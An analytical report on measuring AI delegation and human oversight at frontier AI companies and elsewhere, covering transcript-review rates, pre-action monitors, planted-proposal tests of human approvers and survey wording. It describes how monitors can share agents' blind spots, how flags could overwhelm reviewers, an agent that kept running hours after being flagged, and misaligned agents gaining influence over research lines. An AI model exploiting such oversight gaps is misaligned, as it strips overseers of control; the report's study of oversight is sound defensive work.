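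This makes the comparison between February and August harder to interpret. If Anthropic applied its list of July tasks to February, it would have left out tasks that AI had made unnecessary by July and included some that hardly existed in February. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem when people change what they buy, and they can price both the old shopping basket and the new one. An AI company could do the same by rating a fixed list of February's tasks as well as its current ones.

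### Execution, review and decision-making

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Apollo Research's November 2026 report, divides AI research into execution, review and decision-making. Execution is doing the work, such as writing code or generating training data. Review is monitoring agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work. Decision-making consists of direction-setting and authorisation. Direction-setting is choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation is approving steps where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents.

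Apollo considers execution almost fully delegated. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures measure output and time, so they are weak evidence of who made the choices. Anthropic's agents could write nearly all the code for a project designed entirely by its staff.

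Decision-making is the least delegated function, according to Apollo. People still set higher-level directions, and senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the consequential decisions. Apollo bases this on what the companies have published about their procedures and gives no percentage. Calculating one would require a list of the decisions that count, and it is still unclear which ones the companies intend to leave to people. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

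The report's summary says the rise from under 1% to 26% means companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. AL4 does not show that, because a person approves the output and the task may be routine. Apollo has better evidence of delegated direction-setting in an Anthropic project whose agents designed every experiment, though a person still set the overall direction.

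Anthropic's index would barely change even if the company delegated its most important decisions to Claude. Suppose 10 of the 15,000 tasks were decisions about whether to train or release a model. If every task had equal weight, handing all 10 to Claude would raise the AL4 share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some of these decisions may not be on the list. Epoch AI's tasks include choosing the next experiment, committing large amounts of computing power and deciding what goes into the main model, but Apollo points out that they leave out deciding whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

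### The share of agent activity that people review

Apollo estimates that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity at these companies. OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts its agents produce, so Apollo works it out from other figures:

- Monitoring software that reads transcripts after the agents have acted flags about 100,000 a week.
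- Anthropic says it flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, so there must be between 50 million and 100 million a week.
- People review about 50 a week, which is between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the total.

The 0.01% is therefore a very cautious upper limit for Anthropic, at least 100 times the share that the arithmetic gives.

The calculation depends on how much work a transcript covers. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, the same platform that the monitoring figures cover. If they produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each transcript covered an average of three to six minutes of agent time. The 50 that people read would then represent two and a half to five hours of work, out of about 5 million agent-hours a week.

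Anthropic rates all its measured work below full autonomy, although its safety reviewers see at most one transcript in a million. It can do this because that figure counts only dedicated safety reviews. The figure leaves out engineers who check Claude's code before accepting it, though they are also reviewing an agent's work.

Reading a very small share of transcripts can also be enough if the monitors select them well. The 50 transcripts have the highest priority, so reading them may catch more problems than reading a million at random. Apollo is concerned that the monitors could share blind spots with the agents they watch or miss activity outside their coverage. Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarises the flagged transcripts and people review them.

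A separate monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August and that this monitor had blocked 0.002% of them, or one in 47,000. The monitor is software, so the rest can't be counted as decisions that people approved. The figure also uses "decision" in a much narrower sense than Apollo does, since agents made more than a billion of them in a month.

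When a review comes after an action, the agent can continue in the meantime. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Apollo describes such a delay as a temporary and unintentional handoff, and wants companies to report how long it lasts. It adds that a sudden increase in flags could overwhelm reviewers. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

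### Lines of research that AI leads entirely

Apollo objects that an average like the 26% can hide a project in which AI leads everything. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If the 26 are spread evenly, people do a substantial part of the work on every line. But AI might instead lead every task on two lines and six tasks elsewhere, leaving people only to supervise and approve the work on those two lines. The average is the same, but a misaligned agent would have far more influence over those two lines.

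Apollo wants companies to report the automation level of each category of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. Automation levels by category would not be enough to identify those lines of research, because a category such as fixing failed training runs covers work from many projects. A company would also have to record which project each task belonged to. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels.

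Apollo also suggests measuring the resources that agents can use without approval, especially the computing power they can allocate to experiments they choose. Like the totals that American investment advisers report, this would count the authority agents have, whether or not they use it.

### Testing approval with planted proposals

A company that reserves its most important decisions for people still has to show that those people make them. Apollo suggests planting flawed proposals among those that agents submit for approval, and reporting the share that people override. A planted proposal might recommend releasing a model and cite a safety evaluation that omits the tests the model failed. A director who approved the release would probably not have checked the evaluation.

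Other industries already run similar tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays to see how often the screeners notice them, and American clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the test organisers already know. Apollo has tested the automatic checks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents by inserting failures for them to catch. It reports that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those checks flag.

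The override rate for planted proposals avoids the main weakness of an ordinary override rate, because the company knows that each of these proposals should be rejected. But a director who rejected everything would score 100%, so the company would also need to report how many sound proposals people rejected. Apollo acknowledges that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well they normally review proposals.

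There may also be too few decisions to test. If a company makes 20 major decisions a year and plants four flawed proposals among them, its directors might catch three, or 75%, but their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. If they caught 30 of 40 planted proposals, the range would narrow to roughly 60% to 87%, but they would see twice as many fake proposals as real ones and would soon expect them. The method suits frequent decisions, such as approving code changes, better than the rare ones for which Apollo proposes it.

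Apollo also proposes using planted errors to measure how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. The result would depend heavily on how serious the errors were. At Anthropic, a person sees about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so an error that the monitors caught but ranked as moderate would almost certainly not reach a reviewer.

### Measuring oversight as well as automation

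*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should track how automation affects oversight as well as how much of the work AI does. It defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight people achieve.

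A larger share of AI-led work could widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously in ways that employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code could spend the time checking results. But they could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, while agents produce more experiments and code for them to check. If a company's AI-led share doubled, an outsider would need to know what its researchers did with the time they saved to judge how the gap had changed.

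Chan and colleagues consider three of their proposed oversight metrics the easiest to start with: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do. Permission lists come closest to within-limits execution. The use of AI in high-stakes decisions is closer to Apollo's authorisation, but it could include cases where a manager only asked Claude to summarise the evidence. A company would therefore have to report separately the cases where AI advised, recommended and decided.

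Records of incidents in which AI systems subverted their controls would take more effort to compile, and retrospective studies of how well oversight had worked would take the most. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if companies used AI in more high-stakes decisions and also found more defects in its output, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals, because companies may consider their own figures commercially sensitive.

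### Staff surveys

Chan and colleagues also recommend surveying staff about how much AI helps them, which is one of the easier metrics to collect. Anthropic ran such a survey for its February 2026 risk report, and the research organisation METR reviewed the report's section on automated R&D. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, some of which METR had seen.

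METR later examined Anthropic's progress more closely, with access to internal data and staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

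The two numbers could differ even if nobody exaggerated, because researchers who work faster may still have to wait for computing power or for experiments to finish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that overall progress would double if AI made staff work about five times as fast. If that guess is right, a true 12-fold gain should have more than doubled progress, so the staff probably overestimated their gain.

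Neither number measures delegation, because researchers can work faster and still make every decision. METR's interviews are more relevant. Anthropic's staff told METR that R&D was advancing mainly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. That fits Anthropic's finding that no measured work had reached AL5, but it does not confirm the 26%, since a researcher might describe both AL3 and AL4 work as assistance.

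### Which figures outsiders have checked

| Figure | Where it comes from | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, and over 90% is at AL3 or above | Claude's ratings of Anthropic's records | Apparently none |
| People review about 50 transcripts a week at Anthropic | Anthropic | Apparently none |
| People review under 0.01% of agent activity | Apollo's arithmetic on company figures | Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but not check the inputs |
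| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | METR's analysis of Anthropic's data | METR did the analysis, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Staff are about 12 times as productive | Informal polls and interviews at Anthropic | METR considers the polls very weak evidence |

The redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on the speed of progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Apollo adds that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway through METR's assessment. Anthropic estimated that, in one week in July, safety took about 6% of the computing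 power it used for AI R&D.

Outsiders know even less about companies that have not given them access. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on the companies' "patchy, voluntary releases". OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates for each category of Epoch AI's tasks but not automation levels, so outsiders cannot compare its share of AI-led work with Anthropic's.

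Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. They could check the 26% figure by rating a random sample of 300 of the 15,000 tasks from the original records. Their estimate of the share that Claude leads would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, before allowing for disagreements between raters. They could also ask whoever approved each AL4 task what that person had checked, to find out how much of the 26% was approved without being judged.

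## Surveys of organisations and workers on what AI decides

Few organisations publish records as detailed as Anthropic's, so most figures on what AI decides elsewhere come from surveys, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. The British business leaders who told Confluent that they use AI to make most of their decisions might have given a much lower figure if asked how many took effect without anyone's approval.

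### Human review and intervention

In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said that employees review everything it creates before use. McKinsey's *The state of AI* gives the examples of reviewing a chatbot's response before a customer sees it and an AI-generated image before it goes into marketing materials. A similar share, given as 30% by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who quotes McKinsey's findings on his blog, said that staff check 20% or less of the output. The survey had 1,491 participants in 101 countries, according to Board Agenda.

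The 27% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't show how much AI output people review. If the other 43% of organisations check between a fifth and all of their content, the average share reviewed could be from 36% to 76%. That average would also give equal weight to a firm that makes ten images a month and a retailer whose chatbot answers a million questions.

The question also concerns content, which may or may not involve a decision. A chatbot that tells a customer she can have a refund has made a decision, but a brochure image usually commits nobody to much. "All" is also a surprising answer for chatbots, because an employee can't normally read a live chatbot's replies before the customer does. Some of the 27% may have no such chatbot, and others may have answered for their own department.

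McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June 2026. It does not discuss how much AI output staff review, so it gives no trend in review. In the survey, 50% of respondents said AI helps them make better decisions, a figure that describes advice but would be easy to misquote as one for delegation.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and concentrated on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who gave a number of steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The paper also words the first result as "fewer than 10", so it is unclear whether the 68% includes agents that take exactly ten steps. Pan and colleagues interpret these results as developers deliberately limiting autonomy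 to keep their agents reliable.

The same agents could still look highly autonomous if autonomy were measured by step. If an agent takes nine steps on its own and a person approves the tenth, 90% of its steps ran without sign-off. "Intervention" can mean that a person approves an action, answers a question or corrects a mistake.

Interviews with 20 development teams support the view that developers restrict their agents. In 16 cases, the agent followed a workflow that people had designed in advance. But a fixed workflow can still leave judgements to the agent. One agent in the study, which helps clinicians obtain insurers' approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in that order, but it completes each step on its own, including forming a view on medical necessity.

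Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed systems rely on human-in-the-loop evaluation, based on 31 answers. The questionnaire asked for methods that "give you confidence your agentic/assistant system is consistently producing high quality outputs". Its human-in-the-loop options include expert review, checking citations by hand, and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. A firm could therefore tick a human-in-the-loop method if it red-teamed its agent before launch and then let it run unattended. In two of the case studies with a human in the loop, a model scores each response, experts get the low-scoring ones, and people check only a random sample of the rest, so most of the output may take effect without human review.

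The 68% is based on 60 answers, so its margin of error would be about 12 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample. The respondents came largely from AI events and the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### What respondents mean by delegating

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). They reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work.

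Both figures can be true of the same person, because someone can use Claude for a task and still make the choices in it. The second figure depends on how each person understood "fully delegate". Anthropic notes that some may have meant tasks that need no checking, and others tasks that need only light oversight. Someone who skims Claude's code before accepting it could answer 0% on the first reading and 50% on the second. The question was also about what staff can delegate, which may differ from what they actually delegate.

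In Anthropic's usage logs from the same month, the longest run of Claude Code tool calls without human input in each session averaged about 21 calls across sessions. So staff who say they fully delegate very little may still let an agent take many actions alone before checking the result.

The denominator of the 59% also includes work that would not have happened without Claude. Staff estimated that this extra work was 27% of their Claude-assisted work, which is about 16% of everything they do if both averages use the same unit. Claude would then have a part in about 51% of the remaining work.

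A later Anthropic report on trends in agentic coding repeats the results with less context, saying that "developers" use AI in roughly 60% of their work and can fully delegate only 0–20% of tasks. The original respondents were 132 people at a company that makes a coding agent, and a little over half of them answered 0–20%. They knew their answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

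The word "autonomously" raises the same difficulty in forecasts. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that agentic AI would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions "autonomously" by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. This sounds like the definition that requires no human sign-off, but Gartner does not define a decision or say whether an agent working within a spending cap is autonomous. Eight days earlier, it had predicted that AI agents would augment or automate 50% of business decisions by 2027, a higher figure that also includes decisions in which an agent only helps.

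### Separate questions about execution, involvement and leadership

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, divide delegation into four parts: how much of a task the AI carries out (execution), how involved the person stays (collaboration), how far the AI directs the work (leadership), and who can approve or overrule it (authority). They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each evaluated nine everyday tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and work, for a total of 2,601 evaluations.

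On execution, Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that an AI system could do the task completely, and then: "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The answers spread widely:

| Answer | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

People were most willing to hand over travel and communication tasks and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support. For workplace tasks, such as reviewing job applicants or processing expenses, they chose "the entire amount" in 11.1% of cases.

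In this table, people wanted AI to do a lot or all of the work in 41% of cases. A company that reported only this figure would leave out how much people wanted to collaborate with the AI or have it lead. Learning tasks, such as studying a language, had the third-highest score for execution and one of the highest for collaboration. Mental health tasks had the highest score for collaboration and the lowest for execution. When Wheeler and colleagues held trust in the AI and other factors constant, the answers on collaboration did not predict how much of a task people wanted the AI to do. A one-point increase in how far people wanted the AI to lead went with a 0.2-point increase in execution, on a five-point scale.

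Wheeler and colleagues invited respondents to describe how they would like the AI to do the task. Among the answers they could classify, 48% asked the AI to act on its own, 66% asked it to assist or work alongside them, and about a quarter asked for both. This overlap is awkward for measures that put automation and collaboration at opposite ends of a scale or into separate categories, as the Anthropic Economic Index does with automation and augmentation.

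The wording of each question matters too. Respondents were asked how much collaboration "would be needed for successful completion". Someone who would love to leave their taxes to an agent but doubts that it could manage without help would give a high answer. Wheeler and colleagues call the result "desired collaboration", although the question was about what respondents thought necessary. The leadership question was about a human-AI team, and the person on that team need not be the respondent.

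Authority is the part closest to the definitions of delegation compared here, but it is the only part the questionnaire had no rating scale for, so the evidence comes from written answers. One person wanted the AI to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes", and another wanted it to arrange an appointment but ask before confirming. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, choose or overrule.

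The true share of people who want the final say is probably much higher. The prompt, "How would you like the AI system to perform the task for you?", was about the AI's work, and many people may have taken their own right to refuse for granted. The questionnaire offered "I would want more human judgment or oversight" as a reason for limiting automation only to people who had chosen "none" or "a little", not to those who wanted the AI to do the entire task. A question such as "Should the AI need your approval before it books?" would have measured authority directly.

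The respondents were judging imagined agents, and most were already familiar with AI. Preferences also differ from practice, especially at work, where an employer may choose how much the software does. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier study of 844 job tasks, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

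### One company's answers to six questions

Suppose a travel company's AI agent handles 1,000 customer emails a week. It takes eight steps for each one, such as looking up the booking and checking the refund policy, and then writes a reply. It sends 600 replies itself and passes 400 drafts to staff, who change 20 and send the other 380 as they are. Every Friday, a manager reads 30 of the automatic replies, after customers have received them. Before the launch, staff spent a week trying to trick the agent.

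| Question | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| How much AI content do employees review before use? (McKinsey) | 40% |
| How many steps does the agent take before a person intervenes? (Pan and colleagues) | Eight, or no answer for the replies it sends itself |
| Do human checks give you confidence in the output? (Pan and colleagues) | Yes |
| How much of the work can you fully delegate? (Anthropic) | 60%, or 0% if the Friday check rules it out |
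| What share of decisions does AI make autonomously? (Gartner) | 60% |
| What share of decisions does AI augment or automate? (Gartner) | 100% |

The table paraphrases the two surveys' questions on steps and review, and rewords Gartner's forecasts as questions. The company could truthfully report anything from 0% to 100%.

None of the answers shows whether staff read the 380 drafts they sent unchanged. The rubber-stamp definition gives 60% if they read them all and 98% if they read none. A survey could ask staff how carefully they read, as *Let the Agent Do It?* did with permission requests, but the replies would show only how careful staff believe they are.

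### What respondents may not know

An executive at the travel company might not know that 600 replies go out unread. The 400 drafts are more visible because people handle them, so someone asked to estimate the unattended share could easily put it too low. The person who built the agent would know the design but might not know that a busy team had started sending drafts in batches.

Product settings can also change without respondents noticing. A developer who began using Claude Code after August 2026 could have worked in auto mode from the start and might never have seen most of the decisions the automatic check made.

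Respondents may also count approvals as human decisions, as the employers who spoke to the ICO did. More careful questions, such as how many rejected candidates' files a manager opened, might correct some of these answers. Such questions would help less where people don't recognise the AI's influence, as with many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial.

Surveys can also overstate how much AI decides. Gartner estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI offer genuine agents, and that many others have relabelled chatbots and older automation. A manager who bought a relabelled product may report that agents make decisions when the software only follows a script.

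Surveys are more useful for learning people's reasons and intentions, which logs rarely record. In interviews, Anthropic's engineers said they tended to delegate work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and kept high-level design for themselves. If that is typical, a plain count of delegated tasks overstates how much consequential work people hand over. Several engineers expected to change what they delegated as models improved.

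For the decisions themselves, a survey would do better to ask about a recent case than for a percentage. Researchers could ask the travel company's staff whether anyone read the last reply before it went out, then compare a sample of the answers with the company's logs to see how far the answers were wrong, and in which direction.
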